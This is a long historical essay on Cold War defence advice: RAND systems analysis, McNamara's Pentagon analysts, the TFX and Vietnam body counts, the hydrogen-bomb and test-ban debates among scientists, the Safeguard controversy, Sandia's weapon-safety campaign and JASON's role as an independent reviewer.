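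Other parts of the record fit Kuklick's claim less well. RAND told the Air Force that its main force might not survive the first day of a war, and no service would pay for that finding just to justify its own decisions. Iklé proposed locks that SAC disliked, so he can hardly have been justifying SAC's decision. Kuklick's claim holds up better for large choices, such as how many missiles to buy, than for technical problems that nobody in power had strong feelings about.

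Brodie, who had joined RAND in the 1950s, criticized his own profession in "Why Were We So (Strategically) Wrong?" (1971), written with Vietnam in mind. He thought the civilian strategists, many of them economists, had become expert at comparing weapons and costs but had neglected politics and history. The basing study supports him to some extent. It included methods for calculating how many bombers would be lost to any number of Soviet bombs, but contained much less on why a Soviet government would attack. Trachtenberg's criticism is similar but examines the strategists' ideas more closely. He took them seriously as thinkers, and found that they never reconciled their wish to make nuclear war unthinkable with their wish to keep using the threat of it. In his view, they had largely run out of new ideas by the mid-1960s.

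Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, defended the civilian strategists in his 1968 paper "Strategic Studies and Its Critics". Critics accused them of coldness and false science, with game theory as the main example. Bull answered that the strategists were no less moral than other educated people, and that those who knew game theory did not use it to calculate what governments should do. This fairly describes Schelling, whose arguments need little more than the arithmetic above. Bull also thought that governments might have drifted without the strategists.

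His question is a good one because it specifies what to compare civilian advice with. Judged by what later became known, the advice looks poor on Soviet intentions and missile numbers but rather good on the safety of forces and weapons. It looks better when compared with the advice governments would otherwise have had. The alternative to worrying about SAC's vulnerability was LeMay's private plan to strike first, and the alternative to locks was relying on an unbroken record without accidents. It also makes sense that the advice was better on some subjects than others, because analysts could check claims about tanker costs or warning times against Air Force data but had no such check for claims about what Soviet leaders wanted.

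Whether governments followed the advice had surprisingly little to do with how good it was. Eisenhower mostly ignored the Gaither panel, and he was right to doubt that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Kennedy campaigned on this supposed missile gap. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, publicly dismissed it within weeks of taking office, and satellite photographs had disproved it by that autumn. The administration still built a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

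## What was lost when civilian analysis overrode the people who ran the forces?

In the 1950s RAND advised the Air Force, which was free to ignore it. In 1961 several RAND analysts followed Robert McNamara into the Pentagon, and officers who had once supplied those analysts with data now had to justify their budgets to them. Critics of that arrangement complain of displacement, meaning that a decision loses operational knowledge when another kind of adviser replaces the people who have it.

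Analysts can displace practitioners without anyone acting in bad faith. An analyst who compares two aircraft can put figures on price, range and payload, but not on how a tired crew will maintain the engines on a wet flight deck, and so leaves the crew out of the comparison. If the analyst's office also controls the budget, officers learn that objections without numbers will lose, and they stop raising them. The analysts take the silence for agreement. A fault the officers would have pointed out then stays in the design until somebody flies the aircraft, after the government has spent the money.

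The armed services had a motive to believe this account, so each case needs evidence that the operators knew something the analysts had missed and that the analysts' power kept that knowledge out of the decision.

### The bomber that pilots hated

RAND's first big systems analysis is a case where the analysts were wrong and had no power. Edwin Paxson's team finished *Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis* in 1950, soon after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) describes calculations for more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs. The team looked for the force that would do the most damage per dollar in a single strike, and settled on a huge fleet of cheap bombers much like those of the Second World War. Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots, hated the study. They wanted a bomber that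 would far outperform existing aircraft.

Paxson's team had also ignored how little fissile material the United States had for bombs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a cheap bomber costs 1 unit and has an even chance of reaching its target and returning, while an expensive one costs 3 units and succeeds nine times in ten. Each carries one bomb, and the budget is 300 units.

| Bombs delivered | 300 cheap bombers | 100 costly bombers |
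|---|---|---|
| One raid, plenty of bombs | 150 | 90 |
| One raid, only 100 bombs | 50 | 90 |
| Four raids, plenty of bombs | 281 | 310 |

The cheap fleet wins only under the assumptions Paxson chose. If bombs are scarce, each lost bomber wastes one. If the war lasts for several raids, the costly fleet still has most of its aircraft after the cheap fleet has lost nearly all of its. Sending the spare cheap bombers as decoys would help, and Paxson's team did recommend decoys. But in the second row, the decoys would have to raise the success rate from 50 to over 90 per cent to close the gap.

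So the pilots were right to distrust the result, though perhaps not for the right reasons. They liked fast aircraft, and LeMay wanted the B-52, a jet. The cheaper alternative was a turboprop, which uses a turbine to drive its propellers. The idea was plausible, since the Soviet Union built a turboprop bomber, the Tu-95, which has served for about as long as the B-52. Hounshell notes that the Atomic Energy Commission at first restricted RAND's access to atomic data, and this secrecy may also explain some of RAND's error.

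RAND's staff could not say with confidence what they should be optimising, a difficulty they called the "specification problem". After a second broad study, on air defence, also failed, they gave up on a general science of air warfare and turned to narrower questions, such as where to base the bombers. According to the National Air and Space Museum's *The RAND History Project, Part 2, L-Z*, an index of interviews with former staff, Edward Quade worked on a follow-up that assumed several strikes instead of one. Fisher and Walker write in *Operations Research and the RAND Corporation* that RAND also developed the habits of testing which uncertainties changed the answer and looking for choices that held up across several possible futures. They also credit Paxson's project with stimulating work on computing and dynamic programming, a mathematical method for making decisions in stages.

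The mistake did the Air Force very little harm, because its officers could reject the study and RAND had to listen to their reasons. The officers didn't enjoy the process. Ernst Plesset, who ran RAND's physics department, told the museum's interviewers about RAND's arrogance towards the Air Force.

### McNamara's analysts

McNamara was president of the Ford Motor Company before he came to the Pentagon. In March 1961 he sent the military chiefs and others a list of 76 questions, including why the Navy needed a new class of aircraft carriers, and wanted studies back within weeks. Shapley writes in *Promise and Power* that many senior officers gave dumbfounded, defensive answers, which only made him press harder.

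In an interview with GBH, a Boston broadcaster, Alain Enthoven recalled that before McNamara the military planned strategy and requirements without considering dollars, while the Pentagon's comptroller managed the money and stayed out of military requirements. Nobody had the job of asking whether another wing of bombers was worth more than a new division of troops. Charles Hitch, a RAND economist, became comptroller, and Enthoven built up the Systems Analysis office under him. According to the LBJ Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1968), Enthoven became deputy comptroller in 1961 and was promoted to assistant secretary in 1965.

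Their method was the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System. Hitch's staff grouped spending by military purpose instead of by service, so the Navy's missile submarines appeared alongside the Air Force's bombers and missiles. For each group, they projected forces and costs several years ahead, including the cost of running weapons after buying them. Analysts then compared ways of achieving the same purpose and asked how much an extra billion dollars would add. On the largest questions, Enthoven's office drafted a memorandum for the president. The Joint Chiefs, the heads of the services, commented on the draft.

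Writing the drafts gave the analysts a good deal of influence, because officers had to object to a document built on the analysts' categories and assumptions. Objections that did not fit those categories were easy to set aside. In a lecture at the Naval War College, quoted in Time's *Defense*, Enthoven said there was "no sensible alternative" to "dispassionate, cold analysis" in the nuclear age. War on the Rocks reports that General Thomas White, a former Air Force chief of staff, complained in 1963 of "over-confident, sometimes arrogant young professors".

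### Who has fought a nuclear war?

Enthoven's retort that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general rests on the assumption that authority about a kind of war comes from having fought it. By that standard, neither man had any authority on nuclear war. The retort is a fair answer to someone who is relying on rank, but it doesn't show that the economist is right.

Enthoven's retort to the general works best for questions about how a nuclear war would start, whether it could end before cities were hit, and what Soviet leaders would do after the first explosion. But much of a nuclear war plan consists of things crews do in peacetime, such as getting bombers into the air, refuelling them and passing on orders. Generals had practised these for years, with the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein think reliable intuition needs. On aircraft design or the supply of spare parts, the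 general could have answered that he had far more experience than Enthoven of keeping squadrons flying.

Enthoven could have made nearly the same retort about counter-insurgency, because most senior American officers of the 1960s had learned their trade fighting regular armies in Europe and Korea. The people with relevant experience were British veterans of Malaya, a few Americans who had worked in the Philippines, and the advisers then living in Vietnamese districts. The generals' shortage of experience was a reason to ask these people, but it didn't make an economist's opinion any better.

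### One aircraft for two services

The TFX fighter, later the F-111, is the usual example of civilians overruling airmen. The Air Force wanted an aircraft that could fly far into enemy territory at low altitude and faster than sound. The Navy wanted one that could land on a carrier and circle above the fleet for hours with long-range missiles. Navy officers objected to a shared design, but in 1961 McNamara ordered one aircraft for both services, expecting to save about a billion dollars.

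Boeing and General Dynamics competed to build the TFX, a fighter for the Air Force and Navy, and military evaluators preferred Boeing's design. In November 1962 McNamara and the civilian secretaries of the two services chose General Dynamics, partly because its two versions shared more parts and partly because they thought Boeing's cost estimates unrealistic. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, later found that McNamara had judged those costs himself, without an independent study; the officers he overruled had done more analysis than he had. Enthoven's office did not make the award, although people often blame systems analysis for it.

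The Navy's version was much too heavy. The Navy officially supported it, but when a senator asked Vice Admiral Thomas Connolly for his personal opinion in 1968, Connolly said that no amount of thrust would make it a fighter. Congress soon stopped paying for it. This closely fits the mechanism of displacement, since the problem was discovered late and many naval officers did not share the Navy's official view. The Air Force's version also began badly, with three of the first six aircraft sent to South-East Asia lost within weeks, but it later became a capable bomber and served until the 1990s.

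McNamara's mistake was to insist on one aircraft for both services. It is much harder to say whether he chose the wrong company, since nobody built Boeing's design, and Boeing would also have had to satisfy both services. Air Force officers contributed to the trouble by demanding a long supersonic dash at low level, which led to a long, heavy airframe that was badly suited to a carrier.

### Counting in Vietnam

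In the air war against North Vietnam, civilians overruled officers on the choice of targets. The military-history site Weapons and Warfare recounts that in August 1965 McNamara rejected the Joint Chiefs' proposal to attack oil depots and power plants. North Vietnam began dispersing its industry and building up its air defences, and the Air Force blamed the civilians for undermining the campaign.

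American aircraft finally struck the oil depots in June 1966. They destroyed most of the large storage sites within weeks, but fuel kept moving because the North Vietnamese had spread it around the country in drums and small tanks. It is unclear from the record whether McNamara's delay had made this possible, as the airmen could argue, or whether a country using so little fuel would have managed anyway, as sceptics could argue.

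In the ground war, the best-known failure of measurement was the body count. General William Westmoreland's command chose a strategy of attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than they could be replaced, and judged progress by the number of enemy dead. McNamara's demand for figures encouraged the counting, but the Army itself chose the strategy that made the count so important. Units had strong reasons to exaggerate. Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, surveyed Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam for his book *The War Managers* (1977), and 61 per cent of those who replied said that body counts were often inflated. Hardly any had said so in public during the war. Since this was a fault in their own service's reports, civilian control of the budget cannot fully explain officers' silence.

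Enthoven's analysts were closer to the truth about attrition in Vietnam than the commanders were. By 1967 they had found that the enemy started most of the fighting and could therefore limit its own losses, so sending more American troops would not win a war of attrition. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and his colleague Wayne Smith argued that the war had suffered from too little systematic analysis, though they were defending their own office.

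McNamara's own use of figures is harder to defend. Edward Lansdale, an Air Force officer who had helped to defeat an insurgency in the Philippines, recalled telling McNamara that his list of things to measure lacked the most important one, the feelings of the Vietnamese people, which McNamara could not see how to quantify. An analyst who leaves out such a factor in effect gives it a weight of zero.

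### Two criticisms of the analysts

The physicist Patrick Blackett fought at Jutland as a young naval officer and helped to found operational research, the scientific study of military operations, during the Second World War. His essay "Critique of Some Contemporary Defence Thinking" (1961) contrasted that wartime research, which used records of real attacks and losses, with calculations about nuclear war, for which there were no such records. He thought the newer analysts were presenting speculation as science.

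Wartime analysts also differed in whom they reported to. From 1940 the Royal Air Force attached scientists to its commands in sections that each answered to the commander, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In the American Eighth Air Force, LeMay devised a new bomber formation and analysts showed that it improved accuracy, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Operations Analysis in the Eighth Air Force*. An analyst who answers to the commander can hardly displace him, but is badly placed to tell the commander's superiors that the whole campaign is failing.

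Colin Gray, a British strategist, made a different complaint in "What RAND Hath Wrought" (1971). He argued that civilian strategists had applied ideas developed for deterrence between superpowers to conflicts such as Vietnam, where they knew too little about the politics. On this view, better data about bombing would not have helped much, because the analysts misunderstood how much the North Vietnamese were willing to suffer. Gray's criticism seems the more damaging of the two for the 1960s. Blackett's fits claims about Soviet intentions, but it describes the basing study poorly, because that team had worked from Air Force records.

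### What the services did when left alone

Neither criticism shows that the services would have decided better on their own. Shapley writes that by 1961 leadership was passing to officers who had built their careers on advancing their own service in the quarrels of the 1950s. Hitch complained that the Air Force had favoured its nuclear bombers and missiles while neglecting the transport aircraft and close support that the Army depended on. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Changing of the Guard* (2006) says the "bomber generals" around LeMay held an absolutist belief in strategic air power. Many of them fought hard for the B-70, a very fast high-altitude bomber, even after a Soviet missile brought down a high-flying U-2 in 1960. McNamara was probably right to refuse to put the B-70 into production.

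Operators can also be mistaken about what they are doing. In 1941 David Butt, a civil servant in the British Cabinet Office, examined hundreds of photographs taken during night raids. He found that only about one in three of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Bomber Command had plenty of experience, but its crews could not see where their bombs fell, so they had not learned of their errors by flying more raids.

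The most serious case was the nuclear war plan that Air Force leaders presented to McNamara on 3 February 1961. Weapons and Warfare gives an estimate of up to 600 million deaths, including 100 million in neutral countries. The planners knew how to deliver the weapons, but McNamara's civilians were right to ask for alternatives to using nearly all of them at once. The civilians had some military support. General David Shoup, who commanded the Marines, had objected to a plan that would kill millions of Chinese even if China had not joined the war.

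SAC may have kept resisting coded locks on its weapons after they were installed. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became an analyst at Brookings, wrote that for years the unlocking code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros. The Air Force has denied it. If Blair was right, civilians in Washington believed they had a safeguard that the crews knew was worthless, until a former practitioner told them otherwise.

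### Cohen's unequal dialogue

Eliot Cohen, an American scholar of war and government, proposed a way to keep civilians in charge without losing what officers know. His book *Supreme Command* (2002) studied Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, who all questioned their generals relentlessly, a practice Cohen called an "unequal dialogue". *The New Unequal Dialogue* (Echevarria, 2020) describes it as a candid exchange in which political and military leaders both say what they think of each course of action. The politicians then decide, and they may overrule a commander at any time. Cohen contrasted this with "normal control", under which politicians set the aims and leave the generals to conduct operations.

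To keep operators from going silent, Cohen would require leaders to ask follow-up questions and make it safe for officers to disagree honestly. McNamara demanded written answers to his 76 questions on a short deadline, and the officers reasonably read them as an attack, so the exchange was not the kind of dialogue Cohen had in mind. Cohen thought civilian leaders had failed to argue the strategy of the Vietnam War through with their generals, so he did not conclude that they should have kept out of it.

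The run-up to the Iraq war shows how the dialogue can fail. In 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that stabilising Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, publicly called that "wildly off the mark". Echevarria notes that some research casts doubt on Shinseki's figure too, but he considers the civilians egregiously wrong. They were entitled to overrule Shinseki, but they should not have dismissed his estimate without finding out what it was based on.

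A dialogue goes better if some participants can do both kinds of work. Kent recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that, as a brigadier general, he had to analyse every kind of programme for limiting the damage from a nuclear attack on the United States. His work helped persuade McNamara that the Soviet Union could overcome such defences for less than they would cost to build. Because Kent was an Air Force officer, nobody could dismiss that result as a young professor's theory.

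### Knowledge that disappears through disuse

Operational knowledge can also be lost without anyone overruling the people who have it. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the history of the bomb's spread and on designers' recollections to argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on skills that people pass on in person. If design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the work, even with the documents. In that limited sense, the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

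An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s points the other way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of weapons to design an atomic bomb from unclassified information. They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. But they never had to build it, so the experiment shows that outsiders can get far with the design and leaves open how well they would have handled the construction.

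The designers have a stake in this argument. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, points out that people's positions in disputes about such knowledge tend to follow their interests. A laboratory that wants money or permission to test has reason to stress how easily its skills could be lost. Still, the worry inside the laboratories seems sincere. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied weapons scientists after the United States stopped nuclear testing, found that even using a new epoxy in an old weapon could frighten a design team.

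The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76 submarine warhead, until 1989. When the government decided about a decade later to refurbish the warheads, it had few records of the process, and nearly all the staff who knew it had retired or left. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that problems with making Fogbank again had delayed the work by at least a year and cost $69 million. A government agency that loses its technical staff, which is a concern at the US centre for testing AI models, could lose knowledge in the same way, but much faster.

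Better records would have helped but would not have been enough. Engineers who rebuilt the process found that their Fogbank was sometimes faulty even when they followed the old method. Los Alamos later reported that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the finished material needed, and that modern cleaning methods removed it. The workers of the 1970s and 1980s could not have warned anyone, because they did not know the impurity mattered.

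## Did the people who built the weapons give better advice?

The physicists and engineers who designed nuclear weapons knew things about them that neither generals nor RAND's economists could know. From 1947 they also formally advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian government agency that made the bombs, through its General Advisory Committee of nine scientists and engineers. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, chaired the committee, and Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, was a member.

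### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether the United States should respond with an all-out effort to build the "Super". This bomb would use an atomic explosion to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. It would probably include some tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, to help the deuterium ignite. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that only a full test could show whether a design worked, but it gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years.

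The committee doubted that the Super would be good value. Reactors that made tritium would make less plutonium for atomic bombs, and the area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its energy, roughly as the two-thirds power:

100^(2/3) ≈ 22

1,000^(2/3) = 100

This fits the committee's own estimates that the Super would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb but damage only 20 to 100 times the area. Deuterium was cheap, but several smaller bombs would do more damage for the same total energy, so the committee could not say whether the Super or smaller bombs would cost less per square mile destroyed.

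Moral objections took the members much further than those doubts, which might have justified a slow start. All eight who attended opposed an all-out effort. Six, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment not to develop the Super, which they feared might become a weapon of genocide. Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who called it "an evil thing considered in any light", instead proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge against it. None of the eight opposed atomic weapons as such. In the same report, they asked for a study of how to make more fissile material and for more work on battlefield bombs.

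Edward Teller, who had worked on the Super since 1942, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, wanted to go ahead. They thought that Soviet scientists might already be working on such a bomb and that the United States could not risk coming second. In 1945 Teller had written to Fermi that if the bomb was possible, Americans could only delay it by some years. He was more hopeful about the physics than the committee was, but the committee also gave the bomb a better than even chance of success. The two sides disagreed mainly about what Soviet leaders would do and whether a stock of atomic bombs would deter them, and neither side had learned much about those questions from designing weapons.

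In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners told President Truman that they could not settle the question themselves. Truman reportedly asked his advisers whether the Soviet Union could build the bomb, heard that it could, and ended the meeting within minutes. On 31 January 1950 he ordered the work to continue.

Teller's design turned out not to work. In 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different one, which used radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fuel, and the United States tested it in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb three years later. Oppenheimer's majority had thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade.

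Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, came to believe that the committee had been basically right. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he judged that American atomic bombs would have been a sufficient deterrent even if the Soviet Union had built a hydrogen bomb first. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and continued the Soviet programme anyway. The two views are compatible, because restraint could have been safe for the United States without stopping the Soviet programme. In that case, though, it would not have set the example the majority hoped for.

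Mixing the two kinds of advice later hurt Oppenheimer. At a 1954 hearing on his security clearance, he said the committee had told the commission that its opposition could not be permanent. In the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he then had to agree that the annex he had signed said the bomb should never be produced. The commission revoked his clearance. Other advisers could reasonably have concluded that it was safer not to put moral objections in writing.

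### Hiding a nuclear test

The scientists who had disagreed about the Super soon disagreed about whether to stop testing. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva to assess whether a country could hide a nuclear explosion. They thought a worldwide network of about 170 land stations, with inspectors visiting suspicious sites, could recognise most underground explosions of five kilotons or more. But they had based this estimate largely on a single underground test in Nevada. After more tests that October, American officials thought the same network could do this only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more.

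Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then found a way to cheat on a test ban. If a bomb explodes in the middle of a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back instead of cracking, and the seismic wave is much weaker. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and wanted a test ban, checked the theory and found it sound. He then had the embarrassing job of explaining it to the Soviet delegation.

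A test in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966 showed that such a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of about 70. A five-kiloton bomb would look like an explosion of about 70 tons. But hiding it would take a cavity in the salt roughly 86 metres across:

(4/3) × π × 43³ ≈ 330,000 cubic metres

To cheat, a country would have to dig out all of that salt without anyone noticing. By this stage Bethe and Teller agreed on most of the physics, but Bethe thought cheating on this scale was far-fetched, while Teller thought a closed society could manage it. Teller also thought the United States would lose too much by giving up tests.

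The diplomats argued mainly about how many inspections to allow each year. The United States came down from about 20 to seven, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. Suppose, as an invented example, that the stations record 100 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors choose among them at random. Seven inspections would have a 7 per cent chance of reaching the site of a single hidden test, and three would have a 3 per cent chance. Better instruments that left only 20 tremors unexplained would raise those chances to 35 and 15 per cent. Seismologists could therefore greatly improve the odds of catching a test, but they could not say what odds would deter a Soviet government.

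The treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but leaving underground tests legal. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported it, and Teller, a former director of Livermore, testified against it. Politicians did more than either man to bring it about. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Solly Zuckerman, a British government scientist, complained that the historian Gregg Herken had neglected the "vital impetus" from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and Herken accepted the criticism.

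### Wohlstetter on scientists and seers

Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's bomber-basing study, argued in "Scientists, Seers and Strategy" (Foreign Affairs, April 1963) that the physicists had carried the authority they earned in physics into questions outside their field. In his view, choosing a strategy requires working out how two opposing forces would act on each other under many military and political conditions. Training in physics does not teach anyone to do this, and a scientist who skips it and simply announces what will happen is behaving like a seer.

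The novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow had given him a claim that was easy to criticize. In 1960 Snow said it was certain that, if the arms race continued, some of the bombs would go off within ten years. None did, except in tests. Collins and Evans's warning about scientists who speak outside their specialism applies well to Snow.

The Spectator (1964) called a related chapter by Wohlstetter a "petulant and eloquent attack" on a few scientists, among them Snow, Patrick Blackett and Bertrand Russell. All three criticized Western nuclear policy. Wohlstetter's argument applies just as well to Teller, whose views on Soviet cheating were no more based on physics than Bethe's were.

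In *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, the political scientist Philip Green accused the civilian strategists, including Wohlstetter, of speaking like oracles themselves. He thought their short-run calculations could make policies that were plainly irrational in the long run look rational. Some of the physicists could also point to 20 years of work on military problems. York and Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, wrote in 1964 that the arms race had "no technical solution", and offered this as their professional judgement. They thereby conceded Wohlstetter's point that physics cannot settle such questions, but still relied on their authority as physicists to make it.

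Wohlstetter was right that a physicist's opinion of Soviet intentions deserves no special weight. He was less convincing when he implied that strategists had a better way to judge those intentions, since his own basing study had said little about them. Strategists also couldn't begin their comparisons until someone knew about cavities in salt.

### The anti-missile debate

In March 1969 President Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system of radars and interceptor missiles to protect America's Minuteman missiles from a Soviet first strike. Wohlstetter testified in favour of it. Its leading opponents were Wiesner, Steven Weinberg (a physicist, not the Alvin Weinberg who wrote about trans-science) and George Rathjens (a chemist who had worked on missile defence at the Pentagon).

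Rathjens calculated that about a quarter of the Minuteman force would survive an attack by the Soviet missiles expected in the mid-1970s. Wohlstetter said about 5 per cent. They disagreed about how hard the silos were, how powerful the Soviet warheads would be, and whether Soviet crews could replace missiles that failed. The last assumption can change the answer a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker aims one warhead at each silo, that 75 per cent of its missiles work, and that a warhead that arrives destroys its silo 95 per cent of the time. The share of silos that survives is:

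1 − 0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 0.29

If the attacker can spot most of the failures at launch and send substitutes, so that a working warhead reaches 95 per cent of the silos, the share falls to:

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

Although the dispute was heated, it was a side issue for the opponents. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they conceded that Minuteman would eventually become vulnerable if the Soviet Union built enough missiles. Supporters concentrated on that danger, while the opponents' main argument was that Safeguard, the proposed defence, depended on a few large, expensive radars, which the Soviet Union could attack first.

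The government also used its experts' names misleadingly. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, told a Senate committee that he had consulted Wolfgang Panofsky, a well-known physicist. Panofsky then testified that they had met by chance at an airport and that he opposed the Safeguard plan. In August the Senate let Safeguard go ahead by a single vote.

In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, to which he belonged, to look into his opponents' professional conduct. The society set up a committee, which compared the testimony on Minuteman's vulnerability with the underlying calculations but did not consider whether the country should build Safeguard. Its 136-page report filled the September 1971 issue of the society's journal. According to *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research*, which introduced readers' letters about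 the report, 11 of those pages set out guidelines for the profession.

The committee largely upheld Wohlstetter's complaint. The columnist Joseph Alsop, whose missile gap forecast had been badly wrong, publicised its findings in a column reprinted in *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation*. He reported that the committee had found Rathjens guilty of abusing professional standards, mostly by omitting data that would have weakened his case. The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971) describes the 26-page reply from Rathjens, Weinberg and Wiesner, who called the report the most outrageous performance by an American professional society they knew of. Some members of the society's council also dissented.

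Checking the arithmetic served the public, and operations researchers were well qualified to do it. But the complaint came from a participant in the debate, and his own profession then judged his opponents. The committee examined the question on which their case was weakest and left out the one on which it was strongest. It did not hold the Pentagon's witnesses to the same standard, so it did not censure Packard for his use of Panofsky's name. A fair inquiry would have applied the same checks to both sides' main claims, with judges whom both sides had accepted beforehand.

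*The ORSA Guidelines Report*, a 1982 retrospective, considered the debate itself beneficial because it was the first to explore the technical arguments about such a weapon fully in public. Later events supported each side on its own subject. By the end of the 1970s, the Soviet Union had enough accurate warheads to threaten the Minuteman silos. Safeguard became fully operational at one site in North Dakota in October 1975, and Congress moved to close it almost immediately, partly because its radars were so vulnerable.

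### Peurifoy's warnings

Engineers did have decisive knowledge about weapon safety, but it still took them about 16 years to get the government to act. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, describes how the laboratory developed safety, security and control over use as three separate disciplines. The coded locks of the 1960s were a form of use control, which could stop a soldier from firing a weapon but could not prevent a fire from detonating it.

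In 1968 the Pentagon required new weapons to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in any accident. Sandia's engineers studied what happens to a bomb in a burning aircraft and found that charred circuit boards can conduct electricity, so current might reach the detonators by a path nobody had designed. They put the parts that fire the weapon behind an electrical barrier. A switch in the barrier, called a strong link, lets current through only after it receives a pattern of signals that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Behind the barrier is a weak link, a component that the weapon needs in order to fire. It fails at a lower temperature than the strong link, so a fire disables the weapon before the fire can break down the barrier.

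Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973 and reviewed the existing stockpile. The next year he and a senior colleague, Glenn Fowler, told the Atomic Energy Commission that some older weapons lacked adequate safeguards and that the services should modify or retire them. New bombs with the safeguards began to enter service a couple of years later, but the older ones stayed on alert. Between 1975 and 1990 Sandia used a burned circuit board in briefings to more than 5,000 people.

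The armed services preferred to spend their money on new weapons rather than old ones, which they could always say would soon be retired. No accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, which seemed reassuring. In September 1980, a B-52 carrying nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and burned for hours, but a strong wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons.

Outside pressure grew only at the end of the decade. In 1988 a review panel under Gordon Moe examined the problem, and in 1989 Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn, who raised it with the energy secretary. The story reached the press in 1990. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that in May the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, was still defending the newest submarine warhead, the W-88, as safe "when properly and safely deployed", although officials had been finding problems since 1988. Within weeks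 he took the older missiles off the alert bombers.

The House Armed Services Committee had meanwhile asked three physicists for an independent review. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) concluded that for some warheads the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater than the government had believed, partly because three-dimensional computer models had revealed dangers that simpler ones had not. The physicists mostly confirmed what Sandia's engineers had been saying, but they were much harder to ignore. Sandia designed the safety devices it recommended, so a sceptic could accuse it of trying to create work for itself. The panel had no such stake, and it answered to Congress instead of to the people who had ignored Peurifoy.

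Of the three reviewers, John Foster had designed weapons and run Livermore, Charles Townes had won a Nobel prize for work that led to the laser, and Sidney Drell had advised the government on weapons for decades. They could follow the technical argument, and their careers didn't depend on the laboratory. An equally independent panel of lawyers would probably have had to rely on someone else's judgment of the argument.

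The Los Alamos Study Group campaigns for disarmament, but by 1995 its *Nuclear Weapons Safety* described the panel's concerns as mostly resolved, in large part because old weapons had been retired. The end of the Cold War allowed many of those retirements. Nuclear Watch New Mexico calls Peurifoy, who spent 39 years at Sandia, the driving force behind many of the improvements. He later criticised ambitious programmes to refurbish warheads, because they moved the weapons further from the designs that had passed nuclear tests.

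### JASON

Drell was also a leading member of JASON, a standing group that does this kind of review. It has advised the Pentagon and other agencies since 1959 (Wright, 2019, *NNSA Decision to Renew Jason Science Advisors Contract is the Right Call*). Its members are mostly university scientists who hold security clearances and work for JASON part-time. They do much of that work in a summer session in California, and they choose new members themselves. An agency brings them a question and pays for the study, and the agency's staff and contractors explain the classified details.

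JASON members can see secret data and return to their university jobs if the sponsor dislikes their answer. In 1967 four of them, including Steven Weinberg, examined whether the United States should use tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They largely left morality out and argued that the United States would be worse off, because its bases would be very exposed if the enemy obtained similar weapons. In 1995 Drell led a JASON study of whether the country could keep its weapons reliable without small nuclear tests. Peurifoy, by then retired, took part along with designers from Los Alamos and Livermore. The group concluded that it could, which helped President Clinton support a complete test ban.

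JASON's independence has not protected its funding. In March 2019 the Pentagon cancelled the competition for a new contract, two days before the old one expired. An official told the Federation of American Scientists that he did not know why. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, kept the group going. That December, Congress directed the Pentagon to restore the arrangement.

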